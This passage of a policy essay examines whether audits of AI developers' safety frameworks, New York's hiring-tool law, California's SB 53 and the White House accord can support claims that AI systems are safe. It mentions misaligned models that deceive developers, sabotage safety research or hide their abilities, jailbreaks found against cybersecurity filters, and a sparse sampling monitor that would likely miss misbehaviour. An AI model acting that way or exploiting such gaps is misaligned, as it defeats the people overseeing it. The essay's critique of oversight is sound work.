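Premise 3 is a claim about the world at the end of 2026, and a legislature could in principle make it false. Laws on frontier AI already exist, but a law can impose many duties on a developer without setting how safe its systems must be. The safety claims in developers' own documents have problems with all four conditions. The companies write most of the thresholds themselves and can revise them, so authority and stability are doubtful. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" risk shows which way its assessment moved, but the words have no determinate meaning that an outsider could apply. SecureBio's opposite results on refusals from different variants of GPT-6.2 Astra show that measurement is unsettled too.

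The argument concerns the step from showing that a developer met a requirement to stating that its system is safe. It doesn't imply that frontier systems are dangerous or that compliance tests have no use in AI. An auditor could establish that a developer ran a contractually required test on a particular date, and this might be worth knowing.

That step has a further problem, which would remain even if premise 3 became false. Meeting a settled standard shows that a system is safe only if the standard requires the right things. Building codes give some assurance because engineers have spent a long time learning from collapses and fires which rules prevent them. A legislature could write an equally precise code for frontier AI next year, with numerical requirements and an approved test for each. Auditors could then easily test for compliance, but nobody would yet know how often systems that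 passed went on to cause serious harm.

### Reasonable care and ordinary prudence

Premise 2 is the easiest to attack, because courts and auditors apply open standards all the time. A judge can find that a driver failed to take reasonable care although no statute specifies how often to check the mirror. The Yellow Book's definition of *abuse* similarly covers conduct that falls short of what a prudent person would consider reasonable and necessary business practice in the circumstances.

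INTOSAI allows open standards even in compliance auditing. It distinguishes *regularity*, adherence to formal rules, from *propriety*, observance of general principles of sound financial management and official conduct. Where formal criteria are missing or plainly deficient, auditors may examine propriety if their mandate allows it. One test INTOSAI suggests is whether an official was as careful with public money as a person of ordinary prudence would be with their own.

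If an official buys flood relief supplies without inviting bids, and no procedure exists for emergencies, the auditor can ask whether a prudent person would have skipped the bidding to save lives or property. In another of INTOSAI's examples, a government agreed to reimburse an oil producer's costs but didn't specify which costs were eligible. The company claimed for sports club memberships, holiday celebrations and donations to community events. INTOSAI holds that the government and the company still had to follow principles of propriety, even though the contract was vague. If auditors can reach findings in cases like these, a determinate rule seems unnecessary, and perhaps an auditor could simply ask whether an AI developer had been prudent.

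Defenders of premise 2 can reply that these standards are open in their wording but largely settled in practice. An auditor can judge whether the official overpaid for blankets because blankets have a known price and there have been floods before. INTOSAI discusses a principle that travel allowances should not be a source of profit for officials. Although the principle is vague, an auditor can apply it where no rule sets the amount by comparing the payment with standard fares and the room rates at the official's hotel.

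Rules also tend to grow out of principles as cases accumulate. Many jurisdictions have turned general expectations about open competition and nepotism into formal rules, which auditors then treat as matters of regularity. Courts clarify what counts as reasonable care in a similar way, since each decision gives later judges and lawyers another case to compare with their own. Conflict of interest is partly settled this way. Almost everyone accepts that an official shouldn't award a contract to a spouse, but where no rule lists the forbidden relationships, the auditor has to use professional judgment to decide whether a second cousin is too close.

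This reply is good, but it doesn't fully defend premise 2. INTOSAI accepts that propriety has no universal criteria and that conclusions about it can be less objective than conclusions about formal rules. Courts also had to decide the first cases about cars without any precedents about cars. They could do so because a court must resolve the dispute before it and its ruling binds the parties. An auditor usually lacks that power, so a developer could reject the auditor's idea of prudence and carry on as before.

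The premise is more defensible if it treats settledness as a matter of degree. The less settled the standard, the more extreme the conduct has to be before an auditor can make a finding that knowledgeable people will accept. An auditor could criticise a developer for releasing a frontier model without testing it, even with no precedent, but would find it much harder to say whether a prudent developer should spend three weeks or three months looking for dangerous capabilities. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, the two organisations disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough. Both had plenty of relevant knowledge, but they had no settled standard to consult.

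Open standards have another limitation, even when their meaning is settled. Reasonable care and ordinary prudence are standards for conduct. A driver can take every reasonable precaution and still hit a child who runs into the road. If courts and auditors eventually agreed on what a prudent AI developer does, a developer that passed the test would have shown that it was careful. That would be valuable, and probably better than anything the public has now, but a careful developer could still release a dangerous system, particularly if nobody yet understood the danger. So the argument's conclusion still holds despite the objection, although premise 2 needs to be weaker than it first appeared.

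### New York City's law on hiring tools

A New York City law on AI, Local Law 144, comes much closer to a settled standard. It covers software that employers use to screen applicants or assess employees for promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to make organisations conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

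DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the law's three main requirements. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the latest results on its website, and notify candidates that it will use the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The bias audit measures *disparate impact*, which means that a tool selects people from some groups at lower rates than others, whatever the reason. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group and divides it by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. The result is the group's *impact ratio*. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 24 of the women and 40 of the men:

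- selection rate for women: 24 ÷ 100 = 0.24
- selection rate for men: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40
- impact ratio for women: 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6

The tool therefore selected women at 60% of the rate for men. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a possible problem. The tool would have had to select 32 women to reach 0.8.

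The ratio is easy to calculate but doesn't account for sample size. If the tool had selected 6 of 25 women and 10 of 25 men, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance could easily explain a gap of four people. With 200 applicants, chance is a much less likely explanation. *Null Compliance* also points out that the audits cover only race and gender. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could have a perfect impact ratio for women.

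Local Law 144 does well on the four conditions, on paper. The city has authority over the employers, the ratio has a formula, and employers have had a fixed starting date. The weakest point is the definition of a covered tool, which must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer may honestly be unsure how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

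But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit produces a ratio of 0.6 complies by publishing that ratio and meeting the law's other requirements. It can then keep using the tool under this law, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. New York City (2025) lists among the law's limitations that hiring companies "are not required to take action".

So an employer can follow the rule without achieving its purpose. Another employer can break the rule and still serve part of its purpose, for example by using a tool that selects every group at the same rate but never publishing the audit. A compliance test would correctly pass the first employer and fail the second, because the rule is about publication. The same would be true of a law that required AI developers to publish their models' scores on a bioweapons test without setting a limit on those scores.

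Publication could still help if applicants and journalists used the figures to pressure employers. That doesn't seem to have happened much, partly because so few figures have been published. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers. An outsider can't tell how many of the rest broke the law, since some may not use these tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition.

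Most of the audit results the researchers found met the federal rule of thumb, but the researchers suspected that employers were posting good results and withholding bad ones. A published ratio of 0.6 could invite a discrimination lawsuit, and a company's lawyers might reasonably consider that a bigger risk than a fine for publishing nothing.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It was a performance audit in substance, because the Comptroller assessed whether the department had designed and implemented an effective enforcement system.

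*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the audit's methods. The auditors interviewed staff at three city bodies, read the agency's policies, and made test calls to 311, the city's public information line, to see what happened to complaints about hiring tools. They also rechecked 32 companies that the agency had already reviewed. Academic researchers and a civil liberties group had previously identified these companies as having published bias audits.

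According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so this was a serious weakness, and a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance.

The review of the 32 companies reveals more about settled standards. The agency had found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who did them, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. These violations were unproven, so the true number could be lower, but the two public bodies still got very different results from applying the same law to the same companies.

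The Comptroller attributed the difference to the agency's procedures. Staff had not used their own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the rules must set out an agreed method of measurement and reviewers must use it in their daily work. Some requirements, such as the independence of the bias auditor, may also have left more room for interpretation than the formula for the impact ratio did.

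The 32 companies can't be used to estimate how common violations are across the city. All of them had published something, so the group left out employers that should have published an audit and didn't. The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It relied on complaints, citing limited resources.

Timko and Schmidt report that the agency agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included clearer complaint instructions, better tracking and more technical advice. The agency declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

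A test of the agency's compliance alone might have missed most of this. Local Law 144 allows the agency to look for violations without waiting for complaints but doesn't require it to, so the agency was free to wait. The Comptroller could criticise that choice only by asking whether it worked, which required a judgment about what effective enforcement looks like. Even this broader audit examined how well the city enforced the law, not whether the law had made hiring any fairer.

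## Developers' own safety frameworks as criteria

AI developers have mostly written their own rules, in their safety frameworks, whereas New York City wrote Local Law 144 for employers to follow. GAO accepts an audited body's own policies as a source of criteria, so an auditor could in principle hold a developer to its framework, provided the framework is suitable.

### Thresholds and safeguards

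Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a capability threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

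To use that number, an auditor would need to know how fast Anthropic would otherwise have expected progress to be, and how fast progress was at its quickest before AI contributed much to the research. Two competent auditors could choose different baselines, so the threshold isn't very reliable in GAO's sense. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised it in both April and July 2026.

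The equivalent threshold in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches it if it can bring about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also qualify. The baselines differ, but roughly speaking, a threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

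OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at any Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This could matter in practice, because OpenAI disclosed in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its upcoming model Astra. Anthropic's plan for automated research has no automatic halt, but it includes logging all critical development work and having an outsider review the risk report.

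Some of Anthropic's safeguard commitments are easier to test. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Those classifiers were an early version of its filters against dangerous exchanges. An auditor could run the same attacks against the old and new filters and compare the results.

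This commitment allows exemptions for trusted users, which matters for the months when Anthropic left contractors' exchanges unfiltered. An older version of the policy applied for most of that period. According to Anthropic's changelog, that version required intensive adversarial testing for general-access systems, but only access controls and monitoring for internal use and deployments to "sufficiently trusted users". Whether Anthropic broke its policy would therefore depend on whether the contractors were sufficiently trusted and on how the company controlled and monitored their access.

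OpenAI's main commitment is to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before it deploys a model at the High level, one below Critical. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

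OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model released that February, gives some support to this objection. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past one of the cybersecurity filters and found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six forbidden requests in the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the six were no reason to delay the launch, given their nature and the model's other layers of protection, and its advisory group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Both judgements may well have been right, but an auditor couldn't check them against the framework, which doesn't specify how many jailbreaks are too many.

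Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, centers on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. In its summary of the framework, Google DeepMind promises "proactive mitigation plans to ensure severe risks are mitigated" when models reach those levels. The company will involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". An auditor could check whether a plan exists, but would have little basis for disputing the company's view of when outside help is appropriate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls it an improvement overall but describes the new governance section as thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

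By GAO's characteristics, the three frameworks are relevant and fairly easy to understand. They are less reliable, because so much depends on words like "sufficiently", and less objective, because the company that chose those words also decides whether it has satisfied them. They can also leave out significant information. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, saying the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm, so an auditor using only that framework would not examine persuasion risks.

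### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, gives developers' frameworks legal weight. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that major AI companies must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. The law provides for a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General enforces.

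Under this arrangement, the state gives legal force to rules that the company writes. A developer that ignored its framework in 2025 broke a promise, but doing so now may also break the law. SB 53 does much less to meet the other conditions of a settled standard. It doesn't make vague wording precise or provide a way to measure what a company has promised, and a company can still revise its framework.

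An auditor also has to find the right document, because the best-known frameworks are probably not the ones that SB 53 now requires Anthropic and OpenAI to follow. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which also serves as a public summary for EU rules. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

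OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is also vaguer than its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework lists required safeguards beside each threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats much of the wording of the cybersecurity thresholds but promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that reduce risks to "acceptable levels". Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the law gives companies an incentive to write vaguely, because a specific promise is easier to break and breaking it could cost millions of dollars.

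California could ask developers for more detail in their frameworks, since officials can't verify much if a company has promised only to do what is appropriate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will determine how well the law works.

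### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A public dispute about whether OpenAI had followed its framework arose within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The model was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level at which a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI applied the designation as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had this ability.

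The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without all the safeguards its framework required, and so had potentially violated SB 53. The allegedly missing safeguards protect against a misaligned model, which might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. OpenAI did have other safeguards against people misusing the model for hacking.

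The disagreement was about two neighbouring columns of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment (extensive use inside OpenAI) of a model with High cybersecurity capability, with no further condition. In the risks column, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass the company's technical safeguards, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", could compromise the company's ability to manage all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

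OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that had both abilities. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

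OpenAI's reading is possible, because the safeguards respond to the risks listed beside them and the risk from a misaligned model in that row depends on autonomy. But the requirement is unconditional, and a drafter who wanted to limit it would normally write the limit into it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

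The parties disagreed less about what OpenAI had done. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but acknowledged that the monitoring wasn't in real time and would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report that the framework describes. In audit terms, the condition was fairly clear and the parties were arguing about the criterion.

OpenAI's reading also created a measurement problem, because the model was exempt only if it lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and relied on proxy tests, supported by its experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

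The evidence in the system card was mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed the model still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI's own analysis of simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security lab Irregular tested it on.

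OpenAI seems to have treated uncertainty inconsistently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy because proxy tests and expert assessments gave insufficient evidence of it. Without robust tests, OpenAI could hardly have ruled out long-range autonomy either. If it had been equally cautious about both, the model would have needed the misalignment safeguards under either reading of the table.

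The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and an auditor could reasonably treat a safety framework the same way. The developer had the best opportunity to write clearly, and it would benefit from its own ambiguity if unclear rules were read in its favor.

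When Nolan asked about the case, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Frontier Governance Framework followed in May, and its section on safety mitigations has no equivalent of the disputed requirement.

### When the developer rewrites the criterion

Developers can also drop a commitment before they have to honour it. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these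 recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic reasoned that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If the most careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

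This is a serious argument, and a lone pause might well achieve little. But accepting it weakens the policy as a criterion, because a commitment to pause is most useful when the company has good commercial reasons to continue. The timing is also awkward. On 10 February, in its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but reported that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published the rewrite two weeks later. An auditor would want to read the internal discussions, though the timing doesn't show that this difficulty caused the rewrite.

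Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. To test compliance, an auditor would need to find out what Anthropic believed about its rivals' unreleased work and whether that belief was reasonable.

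In a smaller case from 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic disclosed these lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

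Six months may well be the better rule, but the same company detected the breach, decided how much it mattered and relaxed the requirement. In an ordinary audit, an independent auditor would do at least the first two, and might then recommend a new deadline.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the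 competitor.

An auditor can deal with some of this by recording which version applied on each date. Anthropic makes that possible by publishing old versions of its framework and a log of the changes, though it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A performance auditor could also compare the company's conduct with a commitment it has withdrawn, provided the report says clearly that the commitment no longer applies. Readers could then see whether the company had improved its conduct or lowered its standard.

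### Why let developers write them at all?

The main argument for letting developers write their own criteria is that they know their systems best. They know which filters they use, which tests have stopped being informative and where a model is likely to fail. A legislature probably wouldn't write a requirement as specific as matching the robustness of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

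Developers can also correct their mistakes quickly. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework, readers pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording within six weeks. The Carnegie report warns that governments could entrench ineffective policies by responding too early. GovAI also credits companies' self-written frameworks with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

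Critics can reply that a company can use the same knowledge and flexibility to protect itself. The head of the licensing office, for example, knew the office well and set a lenient target. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company can basically adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it.

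The defence works better for a framework's tests and protections than for its limits on risk. Developers are well placed to choose tests and protections that suit a model, and outsiders can check whether they did what they planned. But a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" also lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, which they are poorly placed to do because they profit from a release while other people bear much of the potential harm.

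### Reviews of compliance

Even a well-written framework needs someone to check whether the company follows it. Homewood and others proposed in 2025 that independent outsiders do this. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite related work by Homewood's group and report little evidence that existing checks cover compliance with safety frameworks. Developers commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certifications, but these supported narrower technical claims.

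Gomez and colleagues examine how developers could set up internal audit teams that report directly to the board. These teams could assess the models, the technical systems around them, or governance, such as who can approve a release and who can override a safety decision. Model tests give the most direct evidence of danger, but they quickly go out of date as new attacks appear. Governance reviews are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but a company with an orderly approval process can still approve a dangerous model.

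Anthropic now promises to commission a third-party compliance review roughly once a year. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published a risk report every three to six months, or whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted version. A reviewer can determine definitely whether such requirements were met, and they are close to settled standards, except that Anthropic can change them. But the review covers only the policy's main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes".

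The policy is also stricter about who reviews Anthropic's risk reports than about who reviews its compliance. Risk report reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their findings. The paragraph on compliance reviews contains no such conditions and no promise to publish the result. Without these safeguards, the public would have to trust both Anthropic's choice of reviewer and its account of what the reviewer found.

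An annual review may also come too late. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. If a developer skipped a required safeguard just after one review, the next reviewer might discover the lapse a year later, after the developer had released three more models.

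## Laws, codes and technical standards as criteria

A developer that writes its own rules can also loosen them, so auditors would be in a stronger position if someone else wrote the criteria. By December 2026, possible outside criteria included a White House accord, state laws, an EU code and a few technical standards.

Laws, codes and technical standards can require a document, a process or a level of safety. A food regulator, for example, could require a restaurant to keep a written hygiene plan, to clean the kitchen every night, or to keep bacteria on the chopping boards below a certain count. A restaurant can have the plan and do the cleaning and still make its customers ill.

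### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the wording. Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
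2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

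The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report of the meeting, which calls the accord "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

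Under the accord, the external auditor's criterion is "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. Auditors of controls usually ask whether a control's design would achieve its purpose and, separately, whether the control worked as designed. The accord's wording clearly covers the second question but may not cover the first.

Suppose a company designs a monitor that checks a random 1% of the exchanges in which its coding model has internet access. If the monitor checks 1% all year, it has operated as intended. But if the model misbehaves in 20 exchanges that year, there is an 82% chance that the monitor checks none of them (0.99 to the power of 20). An auditor could still truthfully report that the control worked, without assessing whether 1% was enough for safety, because this wording leaves that decision to the company.

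The promise that models will not hack or enter systems in unintended ways comes closer to promising a level of safety, since a single break-in would violate it. But the auditor assesses the controls, which might have operated as intended even when the model got past them.

The White House described the auditor's job more broadly in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that companies would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a different job from checking a company's controls. The accord also accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so two companies could both keep the promise and get reports with little in common, if one hired accountants to inspect its logs and the other hired biologists to test its model.

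### Hiring the auditor before the standard exists

A company can meet both deadlines by hiring an auditor on 31 December and adopting its minimum standards a month later. During that month, the auditor can describe the company's controls but can't say whether they meet the standards. It would also be unfair to judge the December controls against standards adopted in January.

In January, the auditor could still arrange access, find out which logs exist and check whether they are complete. It could also read the draft standards and point out wording that nobody could test. A standard that required "timely" review of alerts would be much easier to fix before adoption than after a dispute.

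An auditor who helps a company write its standard will later judge its own work, which the Yellow Book treats as a threat to independence. The auditor could reasonably limit itself to saying that a term such as "timely" is untestable, and leave the company to choose between an hour and a week. Even then, the auditor depends on the company for its fee, and the company chooses the wording knowing who will apply it.

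If the contract fixes the scope and price in December, the company could argue in February that a difficult new standard is outside the agreed work. The auditor would need a clause that brings the final standards into scope, and access to whatever evidence they require.

The board committee's first meeting is due by the same date as the standards. At that meeting, the committee could confirm that the company had hired people and adopted documents, but it would have little evidence about whether the controls worked.

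These are also minimum *internal* standards, so each of the six companies may set a different one. If one company requires serious alerts to be reviewed within an hour and another within a week, both could get clean reports. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop updated safety standards and best practices, which may eventually give auditors common criteria.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter requirements for assessors. Her criticism is still sound, because a reader of two favourable reports could not tell from the accord whether the assessors had done similar work.

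The reported wording also does not mention publication. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, so members of the public may learn only that an auditor exists, although the signatories said the arrangement would give customers and the public confidence.

### What state laws require auditors to compare

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. Its AI law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires an annual compliance audit. The California and New York laws have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

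The audit duty, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts on 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The auditor must compare the developer's conduct with the requirements of one section of the Act. Under that section, the developer has to:

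- publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, such as how it sets capability thresholds and protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- follow that framework, as under California's SB 53
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models
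- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The Act fills some of the gaps in the White House accord. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

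The subject of the framework is catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These thresholds are not a safety standard, because the audit section sets no maximum probability for such an incident. A developer can therefore comply by following a lenient framework.

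Of these criteria, the ban on misleading statements comes closest to testing whether a safety claim is true. If a developer announced that its model couldn't help anyone make a nerve agent when its own tests had shown the opposite, the auditor would have a deviation to report. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor has to ask whether the developer had good grounds for its claim. That question is easier to answer than whether the claim is true, and it is a better one to ask than whether the developer published the right document.

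California's SB 813 focuses on the auditors (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency will consider their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. Applicants propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use on AI systems.

The agency will thus assess auditors against different criteria from those the auditors use to assess AI systems. SB 813 does not require developers to have audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant but does not settle the case.

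A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the bill, which included audits for compliance with state law, assessments against an "advanced safety standard", and a new state commission for AI standards and safety. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the advanced standard.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that a companion law passed on the same day in September. The law creates a state registry of AI auditors, and CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says it bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. The advocacy group also reports that Virginia legislators have so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors, so auditors there have no new criteria to apply.

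By early December, Congress had not required frontier developers to undergo audits. MLex (2026) mentions a bipartisan bill that Representative Lori Trahan and others introduced in July, and quotes an analyst who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". The bill gives auditors no binding criterion unless it passes.

Federal legislation could also remove criteria. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal to override state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies. If Congress adopted it before 2028, the Illinois audit might never take place. Illinois has provided for a smaller change, in which developers could instead comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter requirements, including third-party audits.

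### Federal tests with unpublished criteria

The federal government already examines some models before their release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls later in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

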